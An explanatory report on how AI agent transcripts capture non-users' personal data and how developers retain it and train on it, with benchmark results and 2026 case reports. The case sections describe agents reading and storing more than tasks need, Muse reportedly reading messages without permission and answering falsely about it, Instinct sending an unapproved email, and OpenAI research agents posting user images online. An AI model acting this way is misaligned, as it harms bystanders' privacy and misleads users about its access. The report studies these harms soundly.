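# Other people's data in AI agent transcripts and its use in model training

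## What an agent transcript contains and how it becomes training data

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps by calling tools, such as an email account, a web browser, a file system or a command line. A transcript is the full record of one session: the user's instructions, the model's reasoning and replies, the tool calls, and everything the tools returned. Because people's inboxes and files contain information about others, transcripts do too. When an agent reads a mailbox, the transcript includes messages from people who had no part in the decision to use an agent.

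The companies that develop agents keep transcripts for some time and can train later models on them, usually depending on a setting in the user's account. For people without an account, this raises the legal question of whether a company may use their data based on someone else's account setting, and the technical question of whether a model trained on the data can later reproduce it. Several technology companies had planned to train models on data that agents drew from private messages, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission obtained commitments that they would not, according to its *Statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026).

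### The agent loop

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To make it an agent, developers wrap it in a program that runs tools for it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this program works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a few facts about the user's machine, and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a request for a tool call or a message for the user. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a message for the user. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

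Suppose a tenant is in dispute with a landlord over damp in the bathroom, and asks an agent to work out a fair rent reduction and draft a letter. The agent runs on the tenant's laptop. It has connectors, links that let it read an outside account, to the tenant's mailbox and to a shared drive. The session might go like this:

1. The first prompt holds the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the tenant's request. The model requests a mailbox search for the landlord's address. The connector returns a thread of fourteen messages, and the program appends all of it.
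2. The second prompt includes the thread. One message mentions a folder where the building's residents collect evidence about the damp, so the model requests the files in it. Among the photographs is a doctor's note about asthma that the downstairs neighbour put there.
3. The third prompt includes the thread and the note. The tenant had mentioned a humidity sensor on the wifi, and to find it the model requests a command that lists the devices on the home network. The list also shows a flatmate's phone and a visitor's laptop.
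4. The fourth prompt includes the thread, the note and the device list. The model writes the letter.

Each request Codex sends repeats the whole history, with the old prompt as an exact prefix of the new one. By the time the letter appears, an agent built the same way would have sent the email thread to the developer's servers three times, the medical note twice and the device list once. If the tenant then asks for gentler wording, the agent would send all of them again. Bolin explains that OpenAI chose this design partly so that the server does not have to keep anything between requests, which makes it easier to serve customers who have opted into zero data retention. So although the model has to receive the neighbour's note to use it, the developer does not have to store it.

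A long session eventually exceeds the amount of text the model can process at once. Codex then compacts the conversation, replacing the history with a shorter list of items. An early version had the model write a summary; the current one uses an encrypted item that only the server can interpret. A written summary of the tenant's session might reduce the doctor's note to a remark that the downstairs neighbour has asthma, but that remark would still be information about the neighbour's health.

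### What the tenant's transcript holds

The tenant typed two or three sentences, and nearly everything else in the record came from other sources. Coding sessions give an idea of the usual proportions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes almost 18,000 of them, collected from open-source developers who had opted in to public logging. Of the 11.6 million logged events, about 229,000, or 2 percent, are prompts that a user wrote. The rest include some 2 million tool calls, the values those calls returned, the model's reasoning, and a large number of progress notices that inflate the total. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reports 355,942 tool calls and 41,622 agent replies in an earlier, smaller release of *SWE-chat*, or between eight and nine calls for each reply. These figures count records rather than words and describe programmers rather than tenants,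 but they are consistent with how the loop works, since an agent spends most of a session fetching things.

Much of what an agent fetches is incidental. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026), a study of how to keep local details out of transcripts, lists file paths, internal hostnames, email addresses, process listings and credentials among the things that tools add without the user typing them. One of its examples is a path to a PDF named "layoff_bob", in the legal folder of a company named Acme, on the computer of someone named Alice. The path alone suggests that Bob may be about to lose his job. In another example, a debugging command printed the full command line of a running program, which included a secret access key. Codex also inserts the current working directory into the opening prompt, and in Bolin's own illustration that path contains his username.

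In the landlord dispute, the transcript would hold roughly the following.

| Person | What the transcript holds | What the person agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | The request, the mailbox address, file paths with a username, the draft letter | The developer's terms, and a choice about training |
| Landlord | Name, phone number, bank details, fourteen messages' worth of argument, a remark about selling the flat because of a divorce | Corresponding with the tenant |
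| Plumber copied into the thread | Name, mobile number, an opinion on who caused the leak | Corresponding with the landlord and the tenant |
| Neighbour | Name, date of birth, diagnosis | Showing the note to the other residents |
| Neighbour's doctor | Name, signature, place of work | Writing a note for a patient |
| Flatmate and visitor | Device names, network and hardware addresses | Joining the wifi |

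Only the tenant agreed to anything involving the agent. The neighbour's case is a little less clear, because the neighbour chose to share the note, but only with a handful of residents and for one purpose.

Nearly all of this is personal data, which the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person is identifiable if an identifier such as a name, a location or an online identifier points to them, directly or indirectly. A phone name that includes its owner's first name is clearly personal data. Whether a bare hardware address qualifies is less clear and depends largely on what else its holder can connect it to. The doctor's note is also "data concerning health", which the regulation protects more strictly. The definition of personal data looks stable for now. White's *EU member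 states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported in October 2026 that the member states want to keep it while they amend other parts of the law.

"Third party" is a more ambiguous term. In writing about agents, it usually means someone other than the user, such as the landlord or the neighbour, whose data appears in the transcript. The GDPR uses it for someone other than the data subject (the person the data is about), the organisation that controls the processing, or anyone working for that organisation. Under that definition, the neighbour is the data subject of their own medical note, not a third party to its processing. "Non-user" is therefore the safer word for legal purposes. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses "non-user" for people who never operate the assistant but whom it affects or represents.

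Chen and colleagues reviewed 58 studies and sorted the ways non-users become involved. Some appear in the user's mail, documents and calendars, like the landlord and the neighbour. Others come within range of the assistant's sensors. The flatmate's phone resembles these cases, though the ones in the review mostly involve microphones and cameras. Researchers have paid limited attention to non-users. Of the 123 roles that Chen and colleagues coded, 100 belonged to people who dealt with an assistant directly, and only 8 to people whose information was in someone else's data.

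Transcript formats have a similar gap. Chen and colleagues point out that standard chat formats provide a single "user" role for human input. The landlord's emails arrive instead as tool output, and a tool result in Codex consists of a type, an identifier that links it to the call, and the output itself. The example has no field for whose words these are or what that person agreed to, so to leave the neighbour out of a training set, a developer would first have to find the neighbour in the text.

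### Where copies of the transcript end up

The tenant sees one conversation on a screen, but half a dozen copies of the neighbour's note may exist, each with its own retention period. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, publicly documents most of these copies, so its products are a convenient example.

Claude Code saves one copy of each session on the user's laptop, in a plain-text file that it keeps for 30 days by default so that the user can resume the session. The files are not encrypted, and Anthropic warns that only operating-system permissions protect them. If a tool reads a password from a file, or a command prints one, Claude Code saves the password in the session file. It would save the doctor's note there too.

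Another copy reaches the developer's servers. How long it stays there depends on the type of account and, for consumers, on the training setting. The September 2025 version of Anthropic's *Data policies* set the consumer retention period at 30 days with training off and five years with it on. Xia and Park note that the systems that run the model may also cache prompts for speed.

Agents can also write notes for their own later use. After the tenant's session, these notes might record that the landlord plans to sell and that the neighbour's asthma supports the claim. Claude Code has a memory folder for subagents, which are helpers that the main agent starts for part of a job. Its automatic clean-up skips that folder and leaves deletion to the user. A note about the neighbour could therefore remain after the transcript is deleted and appear in a session about something else.

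Two more copies may be kept, depending on what happens during the session. If the tenant dislikes the letter and sends a bug report, the report can include the transcript, and Anthropic keeps data associated with feedback for five years. If an automated safety system flags the session as a breach of the usage policy, Anthropic keeps the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. A threatening email from the landlord might conceivably trigger such a flag, even though the tenant did nothing wrong.

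The last copy is in a training set. Anthropic filters or obfuscates sensitive data before training, so this copy may differ from the original. It is also the hardest copy to remove. If a user deletes a chat, Anthropic leaves it out of future training but does not take it out of training runs already in progress or models already trained.

Users can make more copies with their own tools. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) draws on 14,789 sessions that an export program called SpecStory had saved into project folders and researchers later gathered from 1,441 repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub. The neighbour can remove the doctor's note from the shared folder at any time, but that doesn't change any of the copies.

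### How a model learns from a transcript

Before training, a developer selects eligible sessions, removes or disguises some sensitive details, and splits the rest into examples. What the model learns from an example depends on the stage of training.

In continued pre-training, which developers also call mid-training, a model already trained on general text is trained further to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of new text. A raw transcript is text, so the model can be trained to predict any part of it, including the doctor's note. For each token in the note, training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable given the text before it. Of the common training stages, this one uses the neighbour's data most directly.

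In supervised fine-tuning, the developer picks sessions that went well and trains the model to imitate what the agent produced, such as the mailbox search, the network command and the letter. The landlord's emails stay in the training data because the model needs them as context, but developers can use loss masking to exclude tool output from what the model has to predict. Some of the neighbour's data may still be left in what the model learns to predict, because the letter may well quote the note.

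Preference or reward training requires a judgement as well as a transcript. A person may compare two drafts of the letter, the tenant may click a thumbs-down, or another model may grade the session. A separate reward model then learns to predict such judgements. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate the success of every session in their collection from 0 to 100, and suggest using these ratings to train reward models. A reward model that grades the tenant's letter on its accuracy would need the emails and the note, or some summary of them, in its input.

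In reinforcement learning, the model acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Developers mostly do this in simulated environments, but Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, uses its customers' real sessions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes the cycle for Composer, the company's coding model. Cursor serves the current version to users, collects billions of tokens from their sessions, and turns the users' reactions into rewards. It then updates the model's weights, tests the result for regressions and releases it. A full cycle takes about five hours. Cursor keeps it short so that the model in training is the same, or almost the same, as the one that produced the data. If a user deletes a session the next morning, Cursor may already have trained on it and released several new versions.

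A transcript can also shape a model without entering its training set. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) builds profiles of user behaviour from the *SWE-chat* sessions, has one model play users with those profiles, and trains other models on the simulated conversations. This method had the best average results at both model sizes in the comparison. It mainly uses how real people respond to an agent and needs the contents of their files much less.

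### Why developers want real sessions

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that simulation has worked well for coding agents, but they see a problem with simulating users. Although a developer can reproduce a computer fairly faithfully, it is much harder to reproduce a person who changes their mind, gives half an instruction or rejects a correct answer, and models that imitate users introduce errors of their own. Training on real sessions avoids this problem. In live comparisons, it raised the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28 percent and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 percent. These gains are small, but Cursor can repeat the process several times a day.

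Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell it is running on a simulated computer, and then behaves differently from how it behaves in production. He says training environments must therefore resemble a user's machine as closely as possible.

Another reason is that real users' prompts are scarce. Baumann and colleagues compared their collection with ten earlier datasets and found that none contained prompts from real users, although eight recorded the agents' tool use. Benchmarks mostly ask for a patch to a known bug, but the most common specific request from real users was to explain existing code, at 18.2 percent of prompts. Users interrupted or pushed back on about half of all turns, and each correction gives developers a free label marking where the agent went wrong.

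Almost all of this evidence comes from programming, where the material is mostly code. The argument should apply more strongly to an agent that handles correspondence. If people are the part that developers cannot simulate, then a tenancy dispute, which consists almost entirely of people and their messages, is harder to simulate than a code repository. The most useful sessions for training such an agent would then likely be those with the most third-party data.

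### How this differs from training on web pages

Language models learn most of their general knowledge from public web pages, and the people named on those pages often never agreed to that either. But anyone could already read those pages before a developer copied them, and people can search for their own names, find the pages and ask the sites to take them down. Only a few residents could read the neighbour's note, and the neighbour can't use a search engine to find the copy that is now in a log.

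The other difference is that the tenant, not the neighbour, chooses whether the session can be used for training and whether to delete it, because both controls are in the tenant's account. The GDPR defines consent as a statement or clear affirmative action by the person the data is about, so the tenant's click can at most count as the tenant's own consent, though consent is only one of the grounds on which a company may process data. The tenant also has little reason to think of the neighbour when choosing, since any harm from a leaked diagnosis would fall on the neighbour. The tenant may not even know that the session contains the neighbour's data. Someone who pastes a document into a chatbot has at least looked at it, but here the agent opened the folder, and the tenant may have read only the letter.

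## Benchmarks of how much agents collect about other people

Until recently, most privacy tests of agents checked only whether a final answer or an outgoing message revealed something it should not have. But a transcript also includes everything the tools returned, so the amount of other people's data in it depends mainly on what the agent acquires, meaning what it reads while working, and much less on what it discloses. If the agent in the tenant's case had opened the neighbour's note and left it out of the letter, it would have disclosed nothing, but the note would still be in the transcript.

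### What agents read

*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) scores acquisition and disclosure separately. The benchmark has 1,182 cases in 16 fields, including healthcare, finance and education. Typically, the agent is an assistant with access to an organisation's records, and a user makes an ordinary request. There is no attacker. The agent always has the same eight tools. Three retrieve data, two list files and their properties, and the other three write a note, send a message or export a report. The agent can take up to six steps, each of which may include several tool calls.

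Before running any model, the researchers fixed the minimum information that each task required. An item counted as necessary only if the agent could not complete the task correctly without it, and every task could be completed with only that minimum. Suppose a user asks for two of a patient's blood test results. The database tool accepts either the names of those two fields or an asterisk, which returns the whole record, including the patient's identity number and home address. An agent over-collects if it sends the asterisk. It can also over-collect by opening an unrelated file in the same folder, loading years of records when the user asked about today, or reading a document whose name marks it as confidential.

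The acquisition score is the share of cases in which at least one tool output contained a sensitive item beyond the minimum. A judge model checks the final answer for disclosure. The researchers then switch off the tools, ask the agent a pointed question about the sensitive item, and have the judge check that reply too. The table gives percentages of all 1,182 cases. Its two columns on final answers add up outcomes that Zhang and colleagues report separately.

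| Model | Completed the task | Over-collected | Over-collected, but gave a clean final answer | Disclosed in the final answer | Disclosed when asked afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 | 52 | 34 | 23 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 48 | 33 | 19 | 52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 29 | 27 | 4 | 47 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 28 | 22 | 8 | 37 |
| Qwen3 30B | 80 | 21 | 19 | 5 | 34 |
| GPT-5.1 | 86 | 21 | 16 | 6 | 25 |
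| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 18 | 14 | 6 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73 | 16 | 13 | 4 | 29 |
| Qwen3 4B | 71 | 11 | 8 | 4 | 19 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 17 |

All ten models collected more data than their tasks required. When they did, between 64 and 92 percent of their final answers revealed none of the extra data, so someone who checked only the answers would have missed most of the over-collection. In one case, a bank's assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4 had to look up the status of a loan application by Sarah Kim, an invented customer. Its answer mentioned nobody else, but one of its searches had also returned other applicants' records, with a note that the immigration status of a man named Omar Hassan was unclear. When the researchers asked afterwards whether any applicant had an unclear status, the model named Hassan.

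Models that completed more tasks also tended to over-collect more, with a rank correlation of 0.82. But GPT-5.1 completed almost exactly as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 and over-collected less than half as often, which suggests that agents can complete tasks without reading so broadly. The newest models in the test, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current products.

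The last column is a less reliable guide to what a transcript contains. The follow-up question can contain a hint about the answer, and in an average of 13 percent of cases the models disclosed the item even though the researchers had detected no earlier over-collection.

Telling the agent to protect privacy helped only partly. When Zhang and colleagues gave five of the models an instruction listing the protected kinds of data, such as health and financial records, more than half of the over-collection remained on each model. It fell from 21 to 12 percent on GPT-5.1 and from 48 to 36 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Confidentiality labels inside the data did not reliably help. In the 44 cases with such labels, seven of the ten models disclosed more under questioning than in the other cases, five of them by at least three percentage points, but 44 cases are too few to show that the labels were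 the cause.

These scores cover only part of the problem for people like the landlord and the neighbour. They show whether an agent collected anything unnecessary, but not how much, and the results do not separate data about the person the task concerns from data about bystanders like Hassan. They also exclude all data the task required, so an agent with a perfect score would still put the landlord's fourteen messages into the tenant's transcript.

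### What agents pass on to other agents

When an agent hands work to subagents, the messages between them can hold personal data that the user never sees. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent, then returned a clean appointment confirmation.

The benchmark consists of 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario stores 29 sensitive fields, of which the task requires three. The researchers ran five models of the GPT-4o generation, either as a single agent or as a coordinator with workers, and analysed 4,979 runs. They checked final answers, messages between agents and shared memory for fields the task didn't require.

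Final answers leaked in 27.2 percent of runs with several agents, compared with 43.2 percent of runs with a single agent. In the runs with several agents, the messages between agents leaked in 68.8 percent, the shared memory in 46.7 percent, and at least one of the three in 68.9 percent. In 41.7 percent of these runs, the leaks were only in the messages or memory, so an auditor who read only the final answers would have missed them.

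El Yagoubi and colleagues conclude that using several agents raises total exposure from 43.2 to 68.9 percent, but the first figure covers one place where data can leak and the second covers three. They acknowledge that final answers are the only fair technical comparison, and the multi-agent systems did better on those. Half of the scenarios included an attack, so the rates do not describe ordinary use. A message between two agents can also count as a leak even if both belong to the same system and no outsider reads it. The message still adds another copy of the patient's record to the logs.

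The rate between agents may be high because models are less careful when they expect a machine to read their output. *The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested this by changing the one sentence of the prompt that described the recipient, either as a person using a secure portal or as an automated agent in a pipeline. The invented record and the privacy policy stayed the same. The researchers also varied the output format between plain text and JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. They ran the four combinations on up to 222 scenarios with each of four models, producing 3,464 responses. The table shows the percentage of responses that leaked personal data.

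| Model | Human, text | Agent, text | Human, JSON | Agent, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 95.5 | 91.4 | 90.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.2 | 96.4 | 80.2 | 90.5 |
| Mistral Large | 94.0 | 96.5 | 90.0 | 92.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.0 | 91.0 | 69.4 | 59.9 |
| All | 83.3 | 94.8 | 82.6 | 83.1 |

In plain text, models leaked 11.5 percentage points more often to an agent than to a human. In JSON, the average difference almost disappeared. The effect was largest for health records, where the plain-text leak rate rose from 59 percent with a human to 83 percent with an agent, and for financial records, where it rose from 79 to almost 99 percent. In legal and corporate scenarios, models already leaked to humans more than 96 percent of the time, which left little room for an increase.

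These rates are high because the researchers wrote the requests to draw out personal data. In a run without adversarial requests, 12 percent of responses leaked. Only the differences between conditions are informative, and a further test on GPT-4o makes their cause less certain. That test added a third recipient, a human software engineer working on a data pipeline. Over 100 scenarios, the model leaked an average of 4.2 fields to the ordinary user, 4.8 to the engineer and 5.0 to the agent. The difference between the engineer and the agent was not statistically significant, so any technical setting may make a model leak more. A similar test on Llama 3.3 70B, the model with the largest jump in the table, found no significant effect, so the evidence for an effect is firm only for GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

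### How much of the research concerns non-users

The people in these benchmarks are often patients or loan applicants, but the benchmarks do not study non-users as a group. The review by Chen and colleagues, which covers research from 2022 to September 2026, identifies five routes by which an assistant built for one user comes to involve other people. These routes can be used to classify non-users. The table's examples adapt them to the tenancy dispute, and its last column shows how the 123 roles that the reviewers coded are divided among them.

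| Route | Example | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| Several people use the same assistant | The tenant and the flatmate share an account | 56 |
| The assistant deals with others for its user | The landlord negotiates with the tenant's agent | 41 |
| Separate users depend on the same memory, cache or other infrastructure | Another customer's session returns the tenant's data | 3 |
| The user's mail or files contain information about someone else | The neighbour's note | 8 |
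| People are near the assistant's sensors or exposed to its output | A microphone picks up the visitor | 15 |

Most of the non-users in the tenant's transcript fall under the fourth route, which appears in only six of the 58 studies. This route includes inference as well as copying, because an agent that can read messages, calendars and documents can combine details from them to infer something sensitive about a friend or relative. PrivacyPeek tests a version of this with a customer whose purchases of prenatal vitamins and baby furniture suggest a pregnancy. Of the seven kinds of over-collection in PrivacyPeek, this kind had the highest average disclosure rate under questioning, at 53 percent.

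The reviewers recorded 118 separate risks. The largest group, with 52, concerned information crossing from one person's context into another's. For 16 of those, researchers argued for the risk without testing it. Chen and colleagues caution that such counts reflect what researchers have chosen to study, not how often harm occurs. Researchers have built tools that give affected people some control by cropping camera images or filtering out bystanders' voices, but the review describes no equivalent for someone whose emails are in a user's mailbox.

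### Counts from real agent logs

No one appears to have published a count of non-users' personal data in real agent transcripts. The closest figures are for credentials and machine names, mostly from programmers and security testers.

*Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) scanned 45 coding-agent sessions from a workplace, containing 102,233 records, and found strings that looked like credentials in 1,326 records from 16 of the sessions. Only 208 matches were high-confidence. These came from five distinct tokens, each appearing about 40 times on average, which suggests that a secret tends to recur once it enters a session.

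*Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reports a much larger scan of 230,935 sessions from an open-source agent framework for security testing. It found pasted credentials in 1,059 sessions, or 0.46 percent, and internal host names, storage names or similar identifiers in 1,758, or 0.76 percent. These shares are far lower than the 16 in 45 from the workplace sessions, probably in part because Mayoral-Vilches scanned prompts and discarded credential matches that seemed to be placeholders. Host names produced 213,463 matches but only 730 distinct values. Many were standard names for software containers or practice machines, which don't identify anyone.

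*Agents in the Wild* (2026) examines public posts rather than transcripts. A scan of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, found 25,376 possible security issues, including 572 strings that resembled access keys. Others included IP addresses, internal web addresses and attempts to manipulate other agents. About a third of the issues came from a single agent.

The count is missing partly because researchers often remove personal details before they analyse or share logs. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) replays developers' real sessions, and its upload page replaces email addresses, computer names, network addresses and the names of code authors with numbered placeholders. The study doesn't report how often it makes these replacements. Another collection, TraceLab, leaves out prompts, tool inputs and agent output, according to *AgentLogs* (2026). *AgentLogs* offers full logs from hundreds of thousands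 of coding sessions on GitHub, so a count for coding work should now be possible.

Counting the details agents collect about other people would require more than searching for fixed patterns. Access keys and the other local details that Xia and Park try to keep out of transcripts often have a recognisable format, but a remark that the downstairs neighbour has asthma does not. When El Yagoubi and colleagues validated the detector for AgentLeak, searches for planted markers and known formats found 18 percent of the leaks. Adding a language model as a judge raised this to 93 percent.

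### What simulated inboxes can and cannot show

Without such counts, most of what researchers know about agents and other people's data comes from invented records. With these, researchers know exactly which items a task requires. Nobody has labelled a real inbox that way, and people would disagree about the labels for many real tasks. Invented records also let researchers change one sentence while keeping everything else constant, and they don't expose any real people.

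These benchmarks cannot measure how often agents encounter sensitive information in ordinary use, because their test cases are built to contain it. Every PrivacyPeek case includes something sensitive, and AgentLeak surrounds three useful fields with about two dozen sensitive ones. Tests on working mailboxes have the same limitation if researchers supply the contents. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers planted private details in an agent owner's email and had someone else ask for the messages. The agent returned them unredacted, including a personal secret about a third person. The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how many real mailboxes contain such secrets or how often anyone asks for them.

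Simulations could also underestimate the problem. PrivacyPeek stops after six steps, whereas a real request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. When an agent needs only a few fields from a record, PrivacyPeek's tools always let it request just those. A real mail connector may not offer that choice and may return the entire thread, including the plumber's mobile number. Models may also behave differently in a test, as Cassano of Cursor has observed of simulated computers. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, reports that no benchmark yet tests an agent across all its data sources under a single privacy policy. Even the tenant's fairly simple request involved a mailbox, a shared drive and a home network.

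A figure such as 21 or 52 percent may therefore be higher or lower than the rate in everyday use. Developers that retain mailbox sessions could check by running a detector over a sample and then publish only the totals.

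## Case reports from agents in use

Reports about agents in everyday use concern real people, whereas researchers invented the people in the benchmarks. Each report describes a single product or event, so the reports show what can happen but not how often it does. Those published between August and October 2026 cover three harms to people whose data an agent had read or a developer had stored.

In the tenancy dispute, the first harm would be over-collection, where the agent reads or writes down more about the neighbour than the letter requires. The second would be keeping data after access ends, for example if the tenant disconnects the shared drive and the developer still has the doctor's note. The third would be a leak, if that copy reached a public website. An agent that reads less would prevent over-collection, automatic deletion would remove the copies left after a user disconnects an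 account, and tighter security would make a leak less likely.

None of the three requires a model to memorize anything. In each, the note is in an ordinary file or database, so a developer could cause all three even if its models could never reproduce any of their training data.

### Muse's pages on its users' contacts

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, at the beginning of September 2026. Its suggested uses included filling in forms, answering emails and negotiating for the user, according to EPIC's *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* (2026), a critical commentary from an American privacy organisation. Each Muse agent runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud and can work with accounts such as email and Instagram. By early October, Muse had about 4 million users, according to TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026).

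Outsiders can see what Meta tells Muse to do with those accounts, because users can open or export the files that hold its instructions and session logs. Meta says it intends this access, and David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs, its AI division, wrote that the company wants users to be able to see the files Muse writes while it works out how to serve them better.

TIME read the instructions and found that Muse keeps pages on the user and on people who come up in the chats, messages and emails it has read, including people who don't use Muse. The pages are updated every hour and record how the user met each contact, which interests they share, what they have argued about, and the "tensions and alliances" in their social group. Every night Muse also analyses the day's conversations with the user, infers goals the user has never stated, and notes which kinds of prompt the user responds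 to. One example in the instructions describes a user who responds better to short nudges after 10 p.m.

If the tenant used Muse, it might have a page on the landlord that mentions the divorce and the planned sale, and another on the neighbour that mentions asthma. The transcripts would contain the same facts anyway, but scattered across sessions. A page gathers them under one person's name and adds conclusions that nobody wrote in any email, such as who in the building sides with whom.

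It is harder to say whether this counts as over-collection. Zhang and colleagues could set a minimum for the data needed in PrivacyPeek because each task began with a specific request. An hourly update doesn't respond to a request, so the minimum depends on the update's purpose. Almost everything on the landlord's page is unnecessary for answering the tenant's next question about the rent. But if the purpose is to make a generally helpful assistant, it is hard to rule out any fact about the landlord as useless, so a minimum would no longer limit what is collected.

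A Meta spokesperson did not dispute the findings and told TIME that Muse remembers what matters most to its users, "including information about others that you choose to share". That describes a user who tells Muse about a friend's birthday fairly well, but it fits less well when a tenant connects a mailbox, because a single choice shares everything in it, including the landlord's remark about a divorce.

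The spokesperson also said that users control how much access Muse gets and can tell it to forget specific things. Forgetting a fact does not necessarily erase the message it came from, and the instructions tell Muse not to point out that this message may remain visible. *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) says that users' contacts have "no way to opt out". The landlord could ask the tenant to make Muse forget the divorce, but would first have to learn that the tenant uses Muse and that it has a page on the subject.

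### Lessons that leave the user's machine

Meta says that it isolates each virtual machine from other people's agents and does not pass the data to its advertising system. But according to the instructions, Muse agents on many machines "teach each other through shared lessons". An agent is supposed to remove users' names and other identifying information before it shares a lesson. A lesson might describe, for example, when nudges are most persuasive.

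The two statements can both be true. Meta told TIME that it de-identifies the lessons and uses them to improve the product as a whole, and that the lessons do not pass directly from one machine to another. By Meta's account, the contents of a mailbox stay where they are, and Meta receives general observations drawn from them.

How much this protects the landlord depends on what a lesson contains. A lesson about the best hour for a reminder reveals nothing about anyone's correspondents, but one about how to handle a landlord who is selling because of a divorce might, even without a name, if it kept enough detail. The instruction to remove "other identifying information" would presumably cover contacts as well as users. But the agent that read the mail also has to decide what in it identifies someone, and TIME reports no test of how well it does so.

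The instructions are good evidence of what Meta designed Muse to do, and Meta's reply supports that reading. They are weaker evidence of what any particular user's pages contain, because agents do not always follow their instructions. They also do not establish that Meta has trained a model on the pages, which is different from using de-identified lessons to improve the product. Meta has said that later in 2026 it will offer encryption that would prevent even the company from reading Muse data, but that option was not available when the article appeared in October.

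### A disputed permission

A second report about Muse concerns its access to private messages. Jason Aten, a writer for the business magazine *Inc*, was messaging his podcast co-host, Stephen Robles, about the new iPhones. Moments later, Muse sent Aten a notification that suggested turning the conversation into a column, offered to prepare research, and flagged a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday. Aten says he never gave Muse permission to read his messages and remembers explicitly refusing it. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* retells his account and adds that Muse gave false answers when he questioned it about its actions.

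The notification is strong evidence that Muse had the contents of the messages, since it referred to two separate conversations. The evidence about permission is weaker, because it is one person's memory of a setting. Aten would have received the same notification if he had granted access on another screen, or if a permission covered more than its label suggested. Muse's answers don't help settle this, because a language model can be wrong about its own access without being designed to deceive. Muse's session logs, which its users can view, would be a better place to check.

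Meta's general position, which a spokesperson gave to TIME two weeks later, is that each person "decides how much access it gets". Aten's account, if correct, contradicts that. The dispute makes little difference to Robles and the editor, because Muse would have had their messages without asking them even if Aten had approved all of that access.

### Instinct and the emails it kept

Instinct is an invitation-only assistant from Spear Street Technology, a company led by the former Sierra researcher Noah Shinn. In August 2026, Claire Vo, a founder of AI products, reported that Instinct summarized her emails three hours after she had disconnected it from her Google account.

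The obvious explanation is that the disconnection had failed and Instinct was still reading her mailbox. The OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, describes the event that way, stating that Instinct "continued accessing inboxes after access was revoked". The OECD labels that summary as AI-generated and cautions readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view.

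The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* gives a different explanation, which it attributes to Vo. The Google connector was off, but Instinct had kept copies of her emails to search later and wrote the summary from them. The last email it had stored was from before the disconnection. If Instinct had still been connected, it should also have had any mail from the next three hours. The database therefore does not treat continued access to the Gmail account as confirmed, and its explanation fits the details better.

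The two faults have different remedies. If a connector keeps working after a user switches it off, the developer has to repair it. But that repair doesn't remove a copy of the mailbox that the developer has already made. An assistant can answer questions about years of email faster if it copies and indexes the messages in advance than if it searches Google's servers each time. Disconnecting the account stops the assistant from fetching new messages but doesn't affect the index.

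Instinct claims in its terms a perpetual and irrevocable licence to store users' data and train on it, according to The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026), a blog post that collects testers' complaints. The post also reports that Instinct at first refused to delete stored Gmail messages. If the post describes the terms correctly, keeping the emails was a planned part of the service. Vo's correspondents would not have seen the terms.

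The same post reports that Katie Jacobs Stanton, who founded the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, said Instinct had sent an "innocuous" email on her behalf without approval. This complaint is about what the agent does rather than what it stores, although any reply to such an email would presumably be stored too.

Vo's case shows that disconnecting an account and deleting the data collected from it can be separate steps. It is a single report from a small private test, and it does not establish how long Spear Street Technology would have kept her emails or whether it trained on them. Muse's "forget" command raises a similar problem because it can leave the original message in place.

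### The 53 images from ChatGPT

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its research environment had posted images from ChatGPT users on outside websites. The agents "sent training and evaluation data to third-party services when they shouldn't have", according to a company post quoted in Geo News' *OpenAI says its AI agents posted user images online in error* (2026). OpenAI identified 53 cases in which an image had gone to an image-hosting site. On the page where it tracks its review of such incidents, the company wrote, "This is not an appropriate use of this data" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*).

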